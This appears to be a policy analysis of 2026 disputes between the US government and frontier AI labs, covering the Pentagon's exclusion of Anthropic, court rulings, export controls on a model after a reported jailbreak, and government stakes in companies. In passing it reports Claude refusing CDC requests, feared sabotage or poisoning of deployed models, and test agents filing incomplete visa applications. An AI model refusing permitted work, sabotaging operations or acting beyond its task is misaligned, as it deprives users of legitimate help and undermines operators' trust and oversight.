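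## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic instead of invoking the DPA. That choice turned a contract negotiation into the most direct test so far of whether a frontier lab can refuse the national security state. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the best record of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the many facts that neither side contested.

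### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and sold on looser terms than its commercial models. By January 2026 those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human making the decision.

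The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and signed its prototype agreement with the company in July 2025. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

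On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the clause general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, where he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Every lab that wanted the Pentagon's business would now have to accept the clause that one supplier had disputed.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. Their emails were polite, but the public argument was less so. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

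The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

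Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours, including the Office of Personnel Management, which does no military work.

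The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, and Anthropic received its notices on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Michael had still not given up on a deal on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

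### What each side feared

The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier deciding which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, gave the best short version of this argument. It said a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but they have no say over Amodei.

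Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic might sabotage a mission by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour partway through if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He relied partly on a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes press reports that the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and that the contractor was Palantir.

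The evidence for sabotage was weak. Michael identified no action Anthropic had taken to stop the operation, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object to it. Government lawyers also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The telephone call is more troubling, because a commander who needs a company's permission during a battle is subject to its veto, even if the company intends the call as a way to relax its rules.

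Anthropic defended its limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, since a mistake could kill people and no human would be there to catch it. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would not solve that problem if the law was out of date. Anthropic also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

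Amodei presented both limits as based on knowledge of the product, but Anthropic also told the court that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values". Better engineering might one day answer the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would not answer the objection to mass surveillance, which a more capable model would make easier.

The two sides also disagreed about what a vendor can do to a model after delivery. Anthropic submitted evidence that Claude does not change once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a later version.

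Testing can reduce that risk, but officials could remove it only by supervising how the lab trains its models. That would give the state a lasting say over one of the lab's core choices, which would be a large step towards a merger.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to a particular court. The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or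 otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: court leaves the exclusion in force |
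| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to explain why milder measures would not work, but the record contained no discussion of any. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating the contract.

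Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on officials' statements, including Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance". She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority.

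The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion in case No. 26-1049. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas treated that training as manipulation under § 4713. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

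Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" that "manipulate" means deliberate deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split was not along party lines.

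The statutory rulings are compatible, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin found that it had acted because of the company's speech. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's finding, because he threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the clause. Anthropic's refusal of the term does much less to explain the rest of the government's response. Officials who only wanted a more flexible supplier had no need to forbid companies such as Boeing from using Claude in their civilian business. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which the contract dispute explains best.

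The September ruling matters for every frontier lab because they all train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of them could count as "manipulating" its product, and the secretary would have wide discretion over which ones to exclude. This is substantial leverage over a lab that needs military customers, but it is much less than the power to run the lab.

### The appeal

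On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the panel had turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor. Anthropic also argued that the panel had excused missing procedures and ignored evidence of retaliation. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

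Full courts grant few requests for a rehearing, but this one has a better chance than most. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

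That same day, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Michael still told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) records his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two in the court record, and they would strengthen the Pentagon's case if Anthropic had insisted on them.

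### OpenAI's contract and the NSA's use of Mythos

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic almost immediately with OpenAI, which announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the department would run the company's models on a classified network and that the agreement included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". He had an interest in saying so, but if the limits only restated existing law, they would not address his objection that the law is out of date.

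Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's court records. Their employers did not need their agreement to deal with the Pentagon, and the brief did not prevent OpenAI's deal.

The government also kept using Anthropic's models. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. This did not break Trump's or Hegseth's orders, which both allowed six months for the transition.

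The use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the designation, because Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, a month after the Pentagon labelled the company a risk. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House on 17 April. Around the same time, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA) began to deploy Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose systems the removal order covered. Reports in June that the NSA was using Mythos to search for flaws in Chinese networks also came before the 180 days ran out at the start of September.

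Michael's explanation in May was that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and repairing software flaws. This is partly reasonable, because an analyst whose model refuses a request can try another tool, while a soldier whose weapon fails to fire may not have time to. But the removal order did not distinguish between these uses, and Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Most likely, parts of the government wanted the model badly enough to ignore the dispute.

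### Whether Anthropic passed the exit test

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, lost most of its military business and kept growing. Investors valued it far more highly when it listed in November than in May, and it still had both of its limits, so it passed the exit test as defined here.

Anthropic had help, however, from Judge Lin, who suspended the orders. In the 27 days before the first suspension, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company still claims to have lost billions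 in business, a figure that no court has confirmed.

Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's growth after March, because by then she had blocked the measures whose effects were in dispute. The same caution applies to using that growth in the exit test. The § 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout, so the growth shows that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's own contracts, but not that it could have survived Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, which on its plain wording covered Anthropic's cloud suppliers. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that ban. A future secretary might find a statute that does, or might achieve much the same result by quietly denying contracts to companies that deal with the lab.

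The case gives some support to both forecasts. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and officials were still asking for its next model a few weeks later, as we would expect if the labs are becoming independent powers. But officials also rejected Anthropic's limits, made all-lawful-uses clauses standard and won a court ruling that they can use against other labs, as we would expect if the state is absorbing them. Anthropic kept control of its own terms, but it could not stop the military from buying AI from another company on different terms.

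The Cairo Review argues that disputes like this one make nationalization plausible, and that the state will probably respond more harshly once a model becomes strategically indispensable. The events of 2026 did not test that prediction. Claude was replaceable, so the Pentagon could expel Anthropic. Mythos may have been much harder to replace, but Anthropic offered it to the government. The prediction will be tested when a lab refuses to supply a model that the armed forces need and cannot get elsewhere.

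## Government control over model releases in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model it had bought. By May 2026, officials were also arguing over who else could have access to such models. In April, Anthropic itself had chosen the first outside users of Mythos. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a month later the Commerce Department was deciding who got the model and fighting with the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. Congress had passed no law giving any of them the authority to decide.

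### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release.

The system starts with classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners with officials. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first.

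The NSA is part of the Defense Department and was already using Mythos, so it would be assessing products it also wanted to use. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing body CAISI, got only a consulting role. Even that role was added late, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the order with a draft from May. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness. Trump later signed the shorter version in private.

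Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But agencies can still restrict a release under other laws, and a later clause preserves all their existing powers. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws.

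### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June as the first version of its Mythos model for the general public, with added safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the directive came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone.

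Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards are meant to prevent, which Amazon had reportedly found. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon, which hosts Claude and is one of the companies Anthropic depends on for compute, had thus supplied the grounds for shutting down Anthropic's best product.

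Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without it. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and monitored use to shut down attacks quickly. The US government had helped test these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone could halt all new releases by frontier labs, according to Investor.bg's *Спирането на модела на Anthropic бележи обрат в САЩ и е предупреждение*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

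Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have known things they could not publish. The Cairo Review thinks secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos was unlikely to be the main reason for the ban. But banning foreigners was a poor match for the stated problem, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The ban makes more sense as a defence against espionage, or as the result of officials using the quickest legal tool they had, which was an export control. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling". The administration had been loosening controls on chip sales to China, and now it was cutting off allied governments that used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their own systems.

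The restriction lasted about 18 days. Informal negotiation ended it, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main participants in the talks with Anthropic, according to Investor.bg. A lawsuit would have been less attractive than in the Pentagon dispute, because export controls are largely exempt from the usual law on challenging agencies.

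### The delay of GPT-5.6

Later in June, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that criticism of the limits on the two companies' models was growing by the end of the month. OpenAI negotiated with the government and released GPT-5.6 widely in July.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* says both labs received "nods" from the government. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Sam Altman called the process "very productive" and said a lab had better be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast."

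The OpenAI episode was much less dramatic than the Fable 5 shutdown, but it is probably better evidence of a shift in release authority. OpenAI delayed a release at officials' request, without any public use of a legal power. It may have felt pressure to comply, having just seen a rival lose its newest models in one evening. But it may also have been content to wait, since it had asked for compulsory government testing a few weeks earlier and a short delay is less disruptive than a forced recall. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if a lab released a model after officials had asked it to hold off.

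The voluntary framework required by the June order was due on 1 August. A source told Axios that agreed standards for jailbreak severity might have spared Anthropic the export controls, so the framework had a real problem to solve. But the administration still had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether labs could share them with foreign governments. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Lawyers writing for Mondaq reached a similar view in the summer, because the threat of export controls backed the voluntary scheme.

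### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so officials cannot use it to stop a release.

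Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs from the group's reported charter: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for excluding Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

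The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is around 1 February 2027. The report is meant to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would not give officials the power to block a model's release.

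Clayton seems to want more than information. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in October (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems. However, Congress had not written any laws on this for the government to enforce. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

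An intelligence chief runs the task force, and his deputies include a senior Pentagon official, which suggests that the administration sees AI as a national security matter. But the task force can only make recommendations, and some of its members have no security role, so it does not by itself transfer any decision rights to the national security state.

### What the labs have asked for

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the same day that Trump signed the June order. It asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff to do it. CAISI would recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments", so developers would keep the authority to release their models. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The plan would also override state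 laws on the same risks.

On 10 June, two days before the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that unsafe models should have their release "blocked or reversed", and compared the rules he wanted to those for aircraft. He welcomed Trump's order but thought it should go further (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He wanted mandatory tests by a qualified third party, with the government stepping in only if a model failed them. The Commerce Department, however, acted without announcing a test or a standard.

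In October, Anthropic told California Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under that proposal, officials would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model, whereas the Fable 5 directive took effect within 90 minutes.

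Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an essay on his own site, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It sets out five elements for a federal law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* summarises:

- Labs would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
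- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's.
- A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Labs would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The waiting period and the thresholds would go beyond anything officials did in 2026, because they would constrain how a lab does its research. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and opposes weakening the companies' legal liability for harm. But he rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead.

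Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and would let labs pass each capability threshold only after showing adequate safeguards. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss the gains models make by reasoning step by step.

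Members of Congress have gone further than OpenAI. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other sponsors, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
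| OpenAI's framework, June | The developer alone | Its own judgment, after a published evaluation |
| Frontier Act, July | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's letter to Newsom, October | A court, at California's request | Serious risk |
| Amodei's second essay, November | The government | Failed safety tests |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Not specified | Inadequate safeguards at a capability threshold |

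### The charge of regulatory capture

Since at least October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage. In August 2026 he attacked a plan from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China caught up (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). He repeated the accusation of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay, pointing to the fixed costs of compliance for makers of small, specialised models.

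The main proposals would probably not cover a start-up that adapts a small model for hospitals. OpenAI would require evaluation only for the most capable models, and the Frontier Act ties its audits to a company's revenue and resources. Fixed costs do favour large companies, so Sacks would be right about a law that treated every model alike. In an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, safety advocates reply instead that small downloadable models are dangerous too, because users can strip out the safeguards. That is a case for wider rules, which would strengthen Sacks's objection about costs.

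Trump had dismissed the September calls for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This is nearly the opposite of the argument that such rules would entrench the big labs, and both arguments can hardly be right.

Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but suspects that a determined lab could game any required risk report.

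If Sacks is right, the labs would be gaining influence over the state, which is the reverse of a merger as defined here. A captured regulator would approve whatever the large labs wanted to release, so in practice those labs would still control releases.

### Regulation or the start of a merger

A medicines regulator can control releases without merging with the drug companies because it works within limits. Washington's handling of AI models in 2026 lacked those limits. The standard for a dangerous jailbreak was either secret or nonexistent. Informal talks settled both disputes. The agency that decides which models to examine belongs to one of the models' largest potential customers. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than rules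 made under a statute.

For those 18 days, Anthropic could not refuse the government and carry on, so it failed the exit test on release authority, a few months after passing it on permitted uses. But a merger also requires the state's control to last, and this control did not. The labs kept releasing models, and according to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model in early December. Officials had shown that they could stop a release within hours, but they had not yet gained a standing right to decide on each one. The arrangement is best described as an informal veto of uncertain strength. It gives the state more power than ordinary regulation does, because no rule limits when officials may use it, but less than a merger would.

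A law that let the government block models might make a merger less likely. It would strengthen the state's formal powers, but it could also bring published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. The effect would depend largely on who held the power. A court or a civilian testing body would have little reason to trade approval for favours. The Pentagon would have a reason to do so, because it could delay a lab's next model until the company accepted a contract clause allowing all lawful uses. The lab would then lose its say over permitted uses as well as releases.

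Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Until Congress or Trump gives way, officials can keep using export controls against individual models, and each lab has to guess what would lead them to do so.

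## United States equity stakes and state-backed AI consortia

The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it made the company switch off Fable 5. But since mid-2025 it has been buying stakes in dozens of other companies, many of which make chips or supply minerals used in weapons and electronics. Officials have talked about taking stakes in the frontier labs too. The terms of the existing deals are a guide to what a stake in a lab would give the state, as long as we consider the money and the decision rights separately.

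### The Intel deal

Intel was once the most valuable American chip maker, but it missed most of the AI boom. The US government had promised it billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, but had paid only $2.2 billion by August 2025. On 22 August, Intel agreed to give the government shares in exchange for the rest.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms of the US government's stake in the company. The Commerce Department would receive 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of Intel, at an average of $20.47 each. The announcement called the government's $8.9 billion payment an investment, but Intel had already been awarded all of the money, $5.7 billion in outstanding grants and about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

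More than a third of the shares went into escrow, to be released as the government makes its Secure Enclave payments. If the programme ends with some of that money unpaid, the government gets half of the shares left in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half.

These shares carry few decision rights. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote for the board's nominees and proposals. It may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement or stop Intel from fulfilling it, and on any attempt to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception matters for the exit test because it lets the government, Intel's largest shareholder, vote against a break with the state, although it has less than 10% of the votes and could lose.

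The agreement also includes warrants, which let the government buy another 240.5 million shares (about 5%) at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, the warrants would then be worth about $10 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. Intel can still sell its foundry business, but the warrants would make a sale very expensive.

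In some ways the government gave up control. The agreement released Intel from most of the conditions on its grants, as far as the law allows. Intel says the agreement also removed the government's right to claw back the first $2.2 billion or to share in the profits. Officials who can withhold the next payment probably have more say over what a company builds than a shareholder who has promised to vote with the board.

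How the government got its Intel shares is more revealing than the rights they carry. On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in Washington on 11 August. He kept his job, but the administration wanted a stake in return, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel’s Tricky Dance With Trump*.

The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) describes how Intel came to accept the government's stake, based on documents unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. On 18 August a Commerce Department official told Intel's finance chief not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to the board's minutes, he said the directors could refuse, but this would have consequences he could not predict, and they should consider the benefits of "having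 a friend in this administration". The directors wanted to renegotiate. The final terms were somewhat better for Intel than the department's first term sheet, which had asked for warrants over another 9.9% of the company, but the directors accepted the stake itself.

The government had its greatest leverage over Intel before it owned any shares, because it was withholding money that Intel badly needed. The president had also shown that he could endanger the chief executive's job with a single social media post.

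The directors may also have had their own reason to agree, because the largest shareholder would now support them in every board election. A shareholder suit appears to target those voting provisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved his case out of Delaware state court in April. Intel and the department maintain that the deal was legal. The deal has paid off so far, with the government's shares worth $27.1 billion at the start of December, though they had been worth more than twice that in June.

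### US Steel, MP Materials and the chip exporters

At US Steel the government obtained much more control without buying ordinary shares. President Biden had blocked the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, but Trump allowed it in June 2025 in return for a golden share. Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration’s investments in corporate stocks raise fears of ‘crony capitalism’* (2026) reports that, among other terms, US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, to close one of its plants before mid-2027, or to close any of the others before mid-2035. The government also appoints one independent director. "We have a golden share, which I control," Trump said.

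Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks these terms amount to nationalization. They come closer to a merger than anything in the Intel agreement, because they last for years and US Steel cannot refuse them. But they cover only a few decisions, mostly about jobs in particular towns, and leave the rest to Nippon Steel. A comparable golden share in a frontier lab might cover releasing models or moving their weights abroad, and would matter far more.

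MP Materials, which operates the only rare-earth mine in the United States, is a more ordinary investment. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the Pentagon agreed in 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock convertible into ordinary shares, along with a ten-year warrant. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the stake at 15%, which makes the Pentagon the largest shareholder. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main rare-earth product for ten years, and the company depends on that guarantee at least as much as on the share purchase. The Commerce Department agreed in 2026 to take a stake of only about 2% in the chip maker GlobalFoundries, which is too small to give the department much say by itself.

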